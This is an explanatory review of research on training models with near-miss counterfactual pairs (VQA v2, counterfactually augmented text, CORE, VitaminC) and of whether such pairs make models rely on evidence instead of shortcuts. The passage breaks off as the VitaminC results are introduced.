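# Whether training on near-miss counterfactual inputs teaches models to rely on evidence

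## What near-miss training is and what would count as relying on evidence

Near-miss training is a family of methods that train machine-learning models on pairs of inputs that look almost alike but have different correct answers. Researchers apply it to models that answer questions about an image, a passage or a retrieved document, because such models often give the right answer without using the material they received. They hope that a model which must answer two nearly identical inputs differently will learn to read the detail that separates them, though it might find some other way to tell them apart.

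Suppose a model is asked "Is there fluid around the lungs?" about a chest X-ray that shows such fluid, called a pleural effusion, and it correctly answers yes. If most of the training questions were about findings that radiologists had reported, yes would be the right answer to most questions of this form. A model that had learned only this pattern would score just as well with the image removed, and it would also answer yes when given the X-ray of a similar patient with clear lungs.

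The *evidence* is the part of the input that determines the correct answer, here the area of the image where fluid would show. The *answer prior* is what a model would answer from the question alone. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but does not determine it, which can be the wording of the question or a mark that a particular hospital's scanner leaves on its images.

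Models do score this way in practice. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of the systems were language models that received only the question, and one of these answered 55.3% correctly, ahead of two of the five systems that received both question and image. It scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions in which the finding was always present, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models from 2025 on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model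 they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### Why a pair should help, and where it can fail

A *near-miss input* is very similar to the original but has a different correct answer, and the two together form a *near-miss pair*. Suppose the correct answer to a question q is y for image x and y′ for image x′. The argument for training on such pairs is that a model that uses only q gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong. Training usually minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which for this model adds up to −log p(y | q) − log p(y′ | q) over the pair. Because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, this sum is at least 2 log 2, about 1.39, which the model reaches by giving each answer a probability of 1/2. To get a lower sum, the model must use some difference between x and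 x′.

That "something" may be a feature other than the evidence. If the scans with fluid tend to come from older patients, or if the software that painted out the fluid left a faint smear, the model can lower its loss by using the age or the smear. The objective does not favour the fluid over either of them. A single pair contains many such differences. Over thousands of pairs, most of them cancel out, and the ones that correlate with the answer remain.

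Near-misses are distinct from hard negatives and hard positives. A *hard negative* is a wrong match that the model currently scores as similar to the right one. For example, a search model might rank a passage about the right person in the wrong year just below the passage that answers the query. Whether a negative is hard depends on the model and can change during training, whereas an input's content and correct answer determine whether it is a near-miss. A *hard positive* is a slightly altered input whose correct answer is unchanged, such as the same X-ray printed a little darker.

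Hard positives matter because *relying on evidence* requires a model to change its answer when the evidence changes in a way that matters, keep it when the change doesn't matter, and be correct in both cases. The table shows three imaginary models, each of which gets the original scan right.

| | Original scan (fluid) | Near-miss (no fluid) | Hard positive (fluid, darker print) |
|---|---|---|---|
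| Correct answer | yes | no | yes |
| Evidence-reader | yes | no | yes |
| Prior-follower | yes | yes (wrong) | yes |
| Change-detector | yes | no | no (wrong) |

The change-detector receives one image at a time, so it cannot compare the two images in a pair. It has learned to recognise some sign that an image is the altered member of a pair, and it switches its answer whenever that sign appears. A near-miss pair supplies only the original and the near-miss, and on those two inputs the change-detector is indistinguishable from the evidence-reader. Correctness also has to be a separate requirement, because a model that answered every question backwards would still change and keep its answers at the right times. The problem is more ordinary when a question has many possible answers. Asked the colour of a fire hydrant, a model may change its answer from "red" to "blue" when the new hydrant is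 yellow.

Real systems are messier than the table. For each X-ray question Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in another patient's image, once with the same label for the finding and once with the opposite label. The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B received the images and answered yes to everything, which makes it a pure prior-follower. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when it did not, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the finding. It was hardly a pure change-detector, though: it answered no to most questions, and kept 86% of its correct answers with no image at all. Four systems, one of them a classifier that receives only the image, changed between 48.4 and 59.5% of their correct answers when the label changed, against 17.7 to 25.7% when it stayed the same. These four do use the image, and they still miss about half of the changes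 that should have altered their answer. (Another patient's X-ray with the same label is a rougher test than a hard positive, because much more than the print has changed.)

### From toy arches to balanced photographs

The term "near miss" goes back to Patrick Winston's *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), an MIT doctoral thesis about a program that learned concepts from scenes of children's building blocks. Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) describes a lesson in four scenes. The program first receives an arch, two upright blocks with a third lying across them, and stores a network of the objects and their relations. In the second scene the uprights touch, and the teacher labels it as not an arch. The program compares the two networks, finds that the uprights touch only in the second, and adds a rule against contact. The third scene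 lacks the support relations and is also labeled as not an arch, so the program makes support compulsory. In the fourth scene a wedge replaces the brick on top and the teacher accepts it as an arch, so the program widens its description to "prism", the smallest class it knows that contains both shapes. In present terms, the two rejected scenes are near-misses and the wedge scene serves as a hard positive.

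Winston's program had an advantage over a neural network because it recorded the difference between two scenes explicitly, in a small built-in vocabulary of relations, so it learned about contact and nothing else. Even then, it needed a procedure for deciding which differences mattered most. Minsky and Papert contrast this with learning by adjusting numerical weights, and complain that no single number there has a meaning of its own. Near-miss training today uses examples like Winston's to train neural networks, which learn by adjusting such weights.

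Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, collected near-miss examples for visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about pictures. They gave paid online workers a clipart scene and a yes-or-no question, and asked them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. Workers were told to try changing facial expressions and poses first, then moving objects, and only then adding or removing them. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?" a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Models got credit only when they answered correctly for both scenes in a pair, so a model that doesn't see the image must score zero. The best model got 9.84% of pairs right after ordinary training and 34.73% after training on a balanced set of similar size.

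On the original, unbalanced test, the same model's accuracy fell from 79.20% to 72.80%, because balanced training had weakened its reliance on the answer prior, which still helped on that test. The gain on pairs is large, but the test pairs came from the same editing procedure as the training pairs, so any habit of the clipart editors that gave away the answer in training would also have helped the model on the test.

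In 2016 nobody could edit photographs this way at scale, so Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, looked for partners among existing pictures. They started from the VQA dataset, where "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". Answering yes to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people had written the questions while looking at the picture and mostly asked about things in it. The answers have to be balanced for each question, because balancing them only across the whole dataset would still have left "yes" as the answer to 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock".

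For each image and question, the researchers found the 24 nearest images by comparing the internal activations of an image-recognition network. A worker then picked one for which the question made sense but the original answer was wrong. For example, "What is the woman doing?" only makes sense for an image with a woman in it. Ten other workers answered the question for the chosen image, and their most common answer became its label. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

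For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable picture. Sometimes the object was so small that the neighbouring images, though similar overall, did not contain it, and sometimes the alternative was too rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. These questions stayed in the dataset without a partner, so their answer prior remained intact. For about 9% of questions, the majority answer for the new picture was the same as for the old one, so those pairs are false negatives and not actual near-misses.

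The winner of that year's VQA challenge scored 60.36% on the old test questions and 54.22% on the balanced ones. A question-only model fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. Retraining the challenge winner on a balanced set as large as the original raised its score on the balanced questions to 56.08%, and retraining it on the full balanced set, about twice that size, raised it to 59.14%. More of the recovery therefore came from the extra data than from the balancing itself.

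Results by pair are more informative. Goyal and colleagues report them for another model, which went from answering both members correctly in 13.5% of pairs to 17.7% after balanced training. The share of pairs to which it gave two identical answers fell from 59.9% to 49.4%. The share with different answers therefore rose by 10.5 points, but the share with both answers correct rose by only 4.2 points, so most of the new changes of answer did not produce a correct pair. A model that had partly learned to read the pictures would show this pattern, and so would one that had only become more likely to change its answer. VQA v2 contains no hard positives by design, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

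### What else differs between the two members

Near-miss pairs can come from retrieval, as in VQA v2, from human editing, as in the clipart dataset, or from machine editing. Each method introduces its own differences between the paired inputs besides the evidence, and a model can use any of these as a shortcut if it coincides with the answer often enough.

A retrieved partner is a real, unedited item, so it has no traces of editing, but it can differ from the original in almost every other way. Chest X-rays of two people differ in the patients' age, build and posture and in the machine used, and some of these differences are correlated with disease. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), a study of machine-generated medical images, reports that in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, patients with pleural effusion are 63.1 years old on average and those without are 58.7. Retrieving the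 most similar image with a different label, as Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) do in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* to train their medical model CORAL, can reproduce that age gap in the training pairs unless the method also matches on age.

The direction of the X-ray is another such difference, since hospitals tend to use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, the four image-using systems changed their correct answers more often after an opposite-label swap than after a same-label swap, by 22.7 to 41.8 percentage points. The margin was 16.1 to 33.5 points on questions where all three images had the same view. Some of the apparent sensitivity to disease may have been sensitivity to the view, although the restricted set of questions could differ in other ways.

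Human editing holds the patient, or the film under review, fixed, but the result also depends on the editor's choices. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review, and the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average (the number of places both changed, divided by the number either changed). The overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. So a review has many features that carry its sentiment, and any one edit changes some of them and leaves the rest.

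Kaushik and colleagues also found eight recurring habits in the editing, including putting words in sarcastic quotation marks and raising a rating from 3 stars to 8. Editing in both directions gives some protection against models learning from traces of editing. Half of the original reviews were positive and half were negative, so whether a review had been edited did not predict its sentiment. If workers had only turned positive reviews negative, any trace of editing would have signaled a negative review. But a model can still learn from habits that appear in only one direction, such as the sarcastic quotation marks. Hand editing is also slow. It took about five minutes and cost about 65 cents per review.

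Machine editing is cheaper and works on photographs and scans, but the generator can leave marks on the image or change more than it should. Deciding what should change takes some knowledge of causes. Fluid around the lung compresses it, so an accurate edit that adds an effusion should also shrink the lung but leave the patient's age alone. A generator trained on scans in which fluid and age go together may also make the patient look older, and the edited pair then has the same flaw as the retrieved one. Work on such generators treats this as a central problem. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) include among the field's aims keeping the patient the same and making changes that respect an underlying causal model. They used their generated X-rays to detect and reduce shortcut learning in a medical classifier.

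As a rule, retrieved pairs are authentic but loosely matched, while edited pairs are tightly matched but partly artificial. Zhang and colleagues predicted in 2015 that pairs of real photographs would differ more coarsely than edited clipart and would be easier for a model to tell apart.

### Retrieving first and editing afterwards

Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, combined the two for text. They worried that editors, human or machine, keep making the same few kinds of change. Asked to contradict the sentence "My taxes are $135", the language model GPT-3 on its own produced "My taxes are not $135", and a classifier trained on enough such pairs can learn that "not" means contradiction.

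CORE begins with a retriever, a model that searches millions of sentences for ones with the opposite label. Dixit and colleagues trained it on a small set of human-edited pairs, with the edited version as the right match and a paraphrase of the original as the hard negative. The retriever therefore learns to place sentences with opposite meanings close together and paraphrases far apart, the reverse of ordinary search training. For a review that called a film "the most opaque, self-indulgent and just plain boring sequel", it returned "The most delightful trailer ever". This has the right sentiment but describes a trailer instead of a film, so it would make a poor near-miss. CORE therefore keeps only its content words and passes them to GPT-3, with the original review and an instruction to reverse the sentiment using those words. GPT-3 produced "the most delightful, self-indulgent and just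 spot on awesome sequel". The new text stays close to the original and takes its vocabulary from real reviews, but it still contains the insult "self-indulgent".

Dixit and colleagues compared retrieved pairs directly with edited ones. They trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews, added counterfactuals for 1,700 of them, and tested it on two sets of reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. Without the counterfactuals, the classifier scored 81.35% and 83.76%. Adding the retrieved sentences unedited lowered the scores to 79.30% and 80.90%, so the loosely matched partners did harm on tests that call for close reading. GPT-3 edits without retrieval raised the scores to 83.40% and 86.22%, and CORE's edits raised them to 84.63% and 86.35%.

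So most of the improvement came from editing. Retrieval added more on text from other sources. On a collection of tweets, CORE reached 78.12%, compared with 75.90% for GPT-3 alone and 75.30% for the classifier trained without added examples. The classifier trained on human edits did better still on the two sets of edited test reviews, scoring 86.68% and 88.54%. But people had edited those test reviews too, and the second set came from the same project that supplied the training edits, so some of that lead may come from familiarity with how those editors worked.

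## Labelled pairs and the features they single out

The simplest way to train on near-miss pairs is to add both members to the training set, each with its own label, without recording which examples are paired. Researchers call the resulting dataset *counterfactually augmented data*. Most of what they know about it comes from text classifiers trained between 2019 and 2023.

Kaushik and colleagues built two such datasets. The first holds 1,707 film reviews for training and one edited version of each. The second is for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise sentence makes a hypothesis sentence true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The premise is the evidence, and the hypothesis works like a question about it. Workers took about 1,670 sentence pairs from SNLI, a large inference dataset, and rewrote each hypothesis twice, once for each label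 it did not have, without changing the premise. In a separate task, they rewrote each premise twice and kept the hypothesis. For example, changing "in front of a grill" to "in front of a chair" in a premise about a young man changes the label for the hypothesis "A man is outside" from entailment to neutral. Other workers checked the labels, and about 9% of the data was discarded.

### Training on originals, on edits and on both

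The table gives the accuracy of two review classifiers, in per cent. The first is a support vector machine (SVM), which here adds up weights for individual words. The second is BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
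| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

When trained on the original reviews, the SVM did no better than guessing on the edited ones. It had given weight to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which name genres rather than opinions. The editors left those words unchanged, so in the combined data each appeared equally often with both labels, and the SVM stopped using them. Trained on the combined data, it scored one to two points lower on the original test than when trained on the same number of unedited reviews.

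The combined training also improved accuracy on reviews that nobody had edited. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, against 80.0% after training on 3,400 originals, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time when Kaushik and colleagues trained it to do so, so the classifiers could have learned to treat edited reviews separately, but that would not explain the gains on unedited ones.

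In the inference data, the effect of training depended on which sentence the workers had edited. BERT scored 44.6% on revised premises after training on 8,300 original sentence pairs, and 64.6% after training on a combined set of the same size. Training on the full SNLI training set of 500,000 pairs gave only 54.3%. Training on revised hypotheses alone gave 47.4%, so edits to the hypothesis taught the model little about using the evidence in the premise. Training on revised premises alone gave 66.3%, but accuracy on the original test fell to 50.6%. The combined set also weakened the answer prior. A network given only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on the original test after training on original pairs and 44.0% after training on the combined set. Always giving the most common label would score 34.7%.

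### Why the edits might work

An explanation came from Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They used a small linear model in which a feature x₁ determines the label y, and an irrelevant feature x₂ shares a common cause z with x₁:

x₁ = bz + noise, x₂ = cz + noise, y = ax₁ + noise

When the model measures x₁ exactly, least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest average squared error, gives x₁ the weight a and the shortcut x₂ the weight zero. If the measurement of x₁ is noisy, x₂ becomes useful because it carries information about z and therefore about the true x₁. Its weight moves further from zero as the noise increases. The researchers argue that a network trained on a limited amount of text has a noisy measurement of meaning in roughly this sense. When an editor sets x₁ by hand, x₁ no longer depends on z, so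 x₂ carries no information about the label even if the measurement of x₁ is noisy.

To test whether editors change the words that matter, the researchers replaced words with random ones before training. If editors do, randomising the edited words should lower scores most on unfamiliar text, where shortcuts are least reliable. An SVM trained on the intact reviews scored 87.8% on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp. Randomising all the edited words lowered its score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Randomising all the other words lowered its film score by about 10 points but raised its Yelp score by 1.5. BERT's Yelp score fell by 31.4 points in the first case and 13.6 in the second, so the unedited words also mattered for BERT. The pattern did not appear when the researchers chose the words by automatic measures of importance, such as how much attention a network gave them.

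This is good reason to think that the edited words are part of the evidence. The linear model cannot show whether they are *all* of it, because the model has only one feature that matters.

### Two features, one of them edited

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, worked out what happens when there are several. In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A group of *robust features* x_r keeps the same relation to the label everywhere, while the relation of the shortcut features x_s may change at test time. In the training data both follow the label in the same way:

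x_r = yμ_r + noise, x_s = yμ_s + noise

The noise has variance 1, and the mean vectors μ_r and μ_s each have norm 1. Concatenating them gives the vector μ, with ‖μ‖² = 2.

Training on original examples alone gives the least-squares weights w = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[xy]. Since E[xy] = μ and E[xxᵀ] = I + μμᵀ, this simplifies to w = μ/(1 + ‖μ‖²) = μ/3. The model puts as much weight on the shortcut as on the robust features because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Without the shortcut, the weights would be μ_r/2 on the robust features and zero elsewhere.

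Each example now gets an edited copy with the opposite label. The editor moves x_r by −2yμ_r, from the average of its own class to the average of the other, and leaves the shortcut x_s unchanged. In the copy, x_r agrees with the new label as well as it agreed with the old one, but x_s still matches the old label. Over the pair, the average product of x_s and the label is therefore (μ_s − μ_s)/2 = 0, and the average product of x_s and x_r is also zero. Least squares then gives x_s zero weight and x_r the weights μ_r/2. The edits thus recover the robust model without anyone needing to know what the shortcut was.

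But suppose the editor changes only some of the robust features, x_r1, and leaves the others, x_r2. Then x_r2, like a shortcut, still points to the old label in the edited copy, so its average product with the label cancels and least squares gives it zero weight. The model uses only x_r1, with weights μ_r1/(1 + a), where a = ‖μ_r1‖² measures how much of the total signal the edits changed.

Proposition 1 of Joshi and He compares this model with one trained without augmentation. The test data are like the training data, except that the shortcut is pure noise, and the error is the average squared difference from the robust model's predictions. The unaugmented model has an error of 1/6. According to the proposition, training on incomplete edits gives a larger error whenever a < (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

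However, the published proof omits a term by treating x_r1 and x_r2 as uncorrelated on the test data, although both depend on the label. With that term restored, the error after incomplete edits is (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), which exceeds 1/6 only when a < 1/2. The conclusion therefore holds only in a weaker form, that partial edits do harm when they change less than half of the signal.

This numerical example has two robust features with means 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1, and one shortcut with mean 1. The last column is the share of test examples predicted with the right sign.

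| Training data | Weight on weaker feature (0.6) | Weight on stronger feature (0.8) | Weight on shortcut | Error | Right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| Edits move both features | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Edits move only the weaker | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 | 72.6% |
| Edits move only the stronger | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.110 | 78.8% |

Editing only the weaker feature (a = 0.36) makes the model worse than no editing, but editing only the stronger one (a = 0.64) helps, although it should do harm according to the published threshold.

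The comparison also depends on how badly the shortcut fails at test time. If the shortcut reversed direction instead of turning into noise, the unaugmented model would fall to 50%, while the model trained with the weaker feature edited would stay at 72.6%. Incomplete edits therefore protect the model against the shortcut but stop it from using part of the evidence.

### One kind of edit at a time

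To look for this blindness in real text, Joshi and He sorted the edits in Kaushik and colleagues' inference data by type. Lexical edits swap a few words for others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" for "running". Insertions only add words, and deletions only remove them. "Resemantic" edits replace a short phrase. Quantifier edits change a number or amount, and negation edits change a "not". They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on every type. The baseline was a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples.

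They ran the experiment with a fixed set of examples and five random seeds, then repeated it with five different samples of examples. Each cell gives the accuracy in the first run, then in the repeat.

| Trained on | Lexical test | Insertion test | Resemantic test | Negation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaugmented SNLI | 75.2 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 71.4 | 76.8 / 73.8 | 69.3 / 66.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 / 81.8 | 68.6 / 74.0 | 71.5 / 74.9 | 66.0 / 68.8 |
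| Insertions | 67.8 / 71.1 | 79.3 / 79.0 | 70.5 / 71.7 | 55.0 / 57.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 / 77.2 | 76.4 / 76.6 | 75.3 / 75.4 | 66.8 / 67.3 |

The first run fits the theory well. Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions but lowered it by 7.4 points on lexical edits and 14.3 points on negation. Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on lexical edits and lowered it on the other types in the table.

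Augmentation did better in the repeat, which is reported in an appendix. Models trained on lexical or resemantic edits beat the baseline on all six types of test, and only the insertion-trained models still fell behind, by about 4 points on lexical edits and 9 on negation. The negation test has just 80 examples, so a single example changes the score by more than a point. In a third version, with 7,000 training examples of which a tenth were edits, the insertion-trained model matched the baseline on negation and slightly beat it on lexical edits. Throughout, training on insertions or lexical edits helped most with test edits of the same kind. The evidence for the stronger claim, that editing one feature makes a model lose others it would have learned, comes mainly from insertions in small training sets.

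Results on a second dataset are similar. For *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) had workers edit yes-or-no questions about passages so that the answer changed. When Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with lexical edits, accuracy rose on all five types of edit they tested. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered accuracy on lexical edits from 65.8% to 63.2%.

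If narrow edits are the problem, mixing types of edit should help. With the total held at 1,400 examples, each added type raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset drawn from ten sources of text, whereas SNLI uses only picture captions. However, the edited data beat ordinary SNLI data on MNLI only below about 2,000 examples and did worse above that, presumably because workers kept making the same few kinds of change.

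### Old shortcuts made stronger

Repetitive editing can also strengthen an existing shortcut. In SNLI, a hypothesis with "no" or "not" is usually a contradiction, because adding a negation is the easiest way to contradict a sentence. Workers who had to turn an entailment into a contradiction often added a negation too. Joshi and He found that among hypotheses with a negation word, the share of contradictions was higher in the edited data than in the originals.

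Models trained on the edited data learned to associate negation words with contradiction. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. On an artificial test that adds the meaningless phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

The edits also strengthened a second bias, in which the label is usually entailment when nearly all the words of a hypothesis also occur in the premise. Whether this harmed the models remains unproven, because both kinds of model scored below 10% on the test designed to expose the bias, which leaves little room for a difference.

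The linear model cannot represent this effect because it treats the shortcut as unchanged by the editor. The cancellation depends on that condition, which fails when a worker writes "not" and changes both the evidence and the shortcut.

### What an edited example is worth

Writing an edited example also takes time the worker could have spent writing a new one. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 examples of the combined inference set, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 originals behind the edits. On MNLI, the model trained on the combined set did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than the one trained on ordinary examples. The combined set contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, against 60,200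 in the ordinary set, as one would expect when most examples are small variations on others. On the artificial negation test, the model trained on the combined set did worse than even the one trained on the originals alone, despite having 6,600 more training examples.

Khashabi and colleagues compared training sets of equal cost. They paid about $0.20 for each edited question, against an estimated $0.60 for a new one, so a cluster of one new question and three edits cost about as much as two new questions. A budget that buys 1,500 new questions would therefore buy about 750 clusters, which contain 3,000 questions in total. At those prices, models trained on clusters did clearly better, by about 10% on questions that experts had edited and 5% on questions from another dataset. The advantage lasted until an edit cost about 0.6 times as much as a new question. When edits cost as much as new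 questions, clustering made no difference on two of the three tests.

These prices may not hold elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about four minutes to edit one sentence of an inference example, and Joshi and He cite a study which found that editing an example costs about as much as writing a new one. Language models have since made edits very cheap, which weakens the objection that edits are expensive but doesn't make them more varied.

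The starting model matters too. In Joshi and He's comparison on MNLI, BERT scored about the same after training on edited data (60.2%) as on ordinary data (59.7%). RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. A model with more pretraining may already learn the less common features from ordinary examples, in which case narrow edits would mostly reduce the variety in its training data.

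### Changing the shortcut and keeping the label

Editors can also change the shortcut and leave the evidence and the label alone, which produces a hard positive instead of a near-miss. In the linear model, if the edited copy reverses x_s and keeps y, the shortcut's average product with the label is zero, and all the robust features keep their proper weights. This requires somebody to know what the shortcut is, whereas editors who reverse the label need to know only what the text means.

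Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, studied a case where the shortcut is known. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to diagnose from a caregiver's writing style. To counter this, they generate versions of each note as other caregivers would have written it, keeping the diagnosis unchanged.

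The usual alternative to augmentation is to reweight the existing notes so that style and diagnosis become independent. Suppose there are two styles and two equally common diagnoses, and that 950 of 1,000 notes follow the pattern while 50 break it. Each of the 50 must then count ten times and each of the others about half. The 50 notes together weigh as much as the other 950, so the result depends heavily on which 50 are in the sample. The error bound for reweighting therefore grows with the strength of the link between style and diagnosis. The bound Feder and colleagues derived for augmentation doesn't have this factor, but it includes a penalty for the distance between the generated notes and the notes the caregivers would really have written. Augmentation therefore needs less data when the shortcut is strong and the edits are accurate.

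Researchers tested targeted rewrites, produced by a language model, on restaurant reviews. They had selected the training data so that mentioning the food correlated with the rating. A classifier trained on these reviews scored 64% when the correlation was absent. Reweighting raised the score to 68%, and the targeted rewrites raised it to 75%. Simply asking the language model for more examples lowered it from 64% to 62%. On clinical notes from an unfamiliar hospital, targeted rewrites improved precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8.

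The same kind of edit can also work without training. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) rewrite each test input once for every value of the shortcut and average the model's answers. Under their assumptions, the shortcut shifts the log-odds of the answer by an amount that depends only on its value. Suppose a phrase occurs in 80% of positive training texts and 20% of negative ones. A text whose real content makes "positive" 70% likely then gets 90% with the phrase and 37% without it. The average is 64% whether or not the original text had the phrase, so the phrase no longer affects the result. Texts are ranked correctly, though 64% is slightly below the true 70%. Across six large language models and two classification tasks, the method often came close to fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut was balanced.

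### Larger models and machine-written edits

The experiments with human edits used models that are tiny by present standards, so they are mainly of historical interest. Few studies have followed them up directly. *COFFEQA* (2026), a paper on training small question-answering models, notes that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models "has received limited attention". Much of the recent work uses a large model to write the edits and then trains a small one on them.

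In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) chose edits that target known shortcuts. He searched SNLI for phrases that reveal the label, such as "nobody is", which appears only in hypotheses labelled contradiction. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the *premise* so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. This avoids the trouble with negation because the shortcut is in the hypothesis, which is not edited. After training on about 14,600 such pairs together with ordinary examples, ELECTRA, a small model, answered both members correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result does not show how the model would handle other kinds of edit.

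Other 2026 papers report similar results. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that validated edits raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, but accuracy on the ordinary test only from 87.2% to 88.4%. Edits made by swapping words from a list raised accuracy on the pairs by 1.3 points and slightly lowered it on the ordinary test. In *Macro* (2026), which covers several languages, machine-written edits from one method improved accuracy on both datasets, while edits from a weaker method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%.

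Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to judge whether a response meets a criterion, such as containing no hallucination. For each labelled response, one language model wrote a version that should get the opposite verdict, and a second model had to confirm this with the two responses in either order. Adding these pairs to the training data raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 87.9 to 90.4, with gains on all six criteria. The test used ordinary single responses, so the benefit was not confined to edited ones. In training on the pairs, the model received both responses together and had to say which one met the criterion, so it could compare them directly, as Winston's program did with its arches.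 The main experiment did not test the flipped responses as ordinary labelled examples, so the gain may come as much from the comparison as from the edits.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes training a transformer on questions with a counterfactual assumption in the prompt. The model learned to use the assumption, but did poorly when the assumption was irrelevant and it should have answered from what it already knew. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses a related problem, that editing a relevant quality of an answer may also change irrelevant ones. Its training data for reward models, which score other models' answers, therefore combine pairs that differ in a relevant quality, where one answer should win, with pairs whose differences have no bearing on the question, where the correct verdict is a tie.

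## Near-identical passages in fact checking and question answering

In automatic fact checking, a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to settle it. The claim serves as the question and the passage as the evidence. Models can also do well without the passage. On FEVER, a large dataset of claims that workers wrote from Wikipedia articles, a classifier that read only the claim reached 61.7% accuracy, because a claim's wording often indicates whether it is false.

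To remove this cue, *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) uses near-miss pairs from Wikipedia's revision history. When an editor updates a sales figure, the old and new sentences differ by a few words, and a claim about the figure can be true of one and false of the other. From about 200 million revisions, a classifier picked 305,000 edited sentences that seemed likely to change a fact, and annotators confirmed that 35% of them did. For each confirmed edit, other workers wrote one claim that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. This shortened example concerns sales of the Toyota Prius.

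| | Claim: fewer than 5 million sold | Claim: more than 5 million sold |
|---|---|---|
| Old sentence (4.7 million) | supported | refuted |
| New sentence (5.264 million) | refuted | supported |

A model that reads only the claim or only the passage gets two of these four cases wrong. On a full set of four, the change-detector described earlier therefore gains nothing by recognising which sentence was revised. The workers also avoided copying words and numbers into the claims, so that a verifier could not rely on counting shared words.

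The VitaminC dataset has about 326,000 claim-passage pairs from real revisions and 163,000 from sentences that workers edited by hand. On the pairs from real revisions, a classifier given only the claim scored 50%, the same as always answering "supports".

### What models gained from VitaminC

The table gives results in per cent for the larger of two versions of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. The first column is the share of FEVER claims for which the model's verdict changed when a new passage called for a different verdict. The second column uses claims that participants in a competition wrote to defeat models trained on FEVER, and the third uses hand-edited claims and passages.

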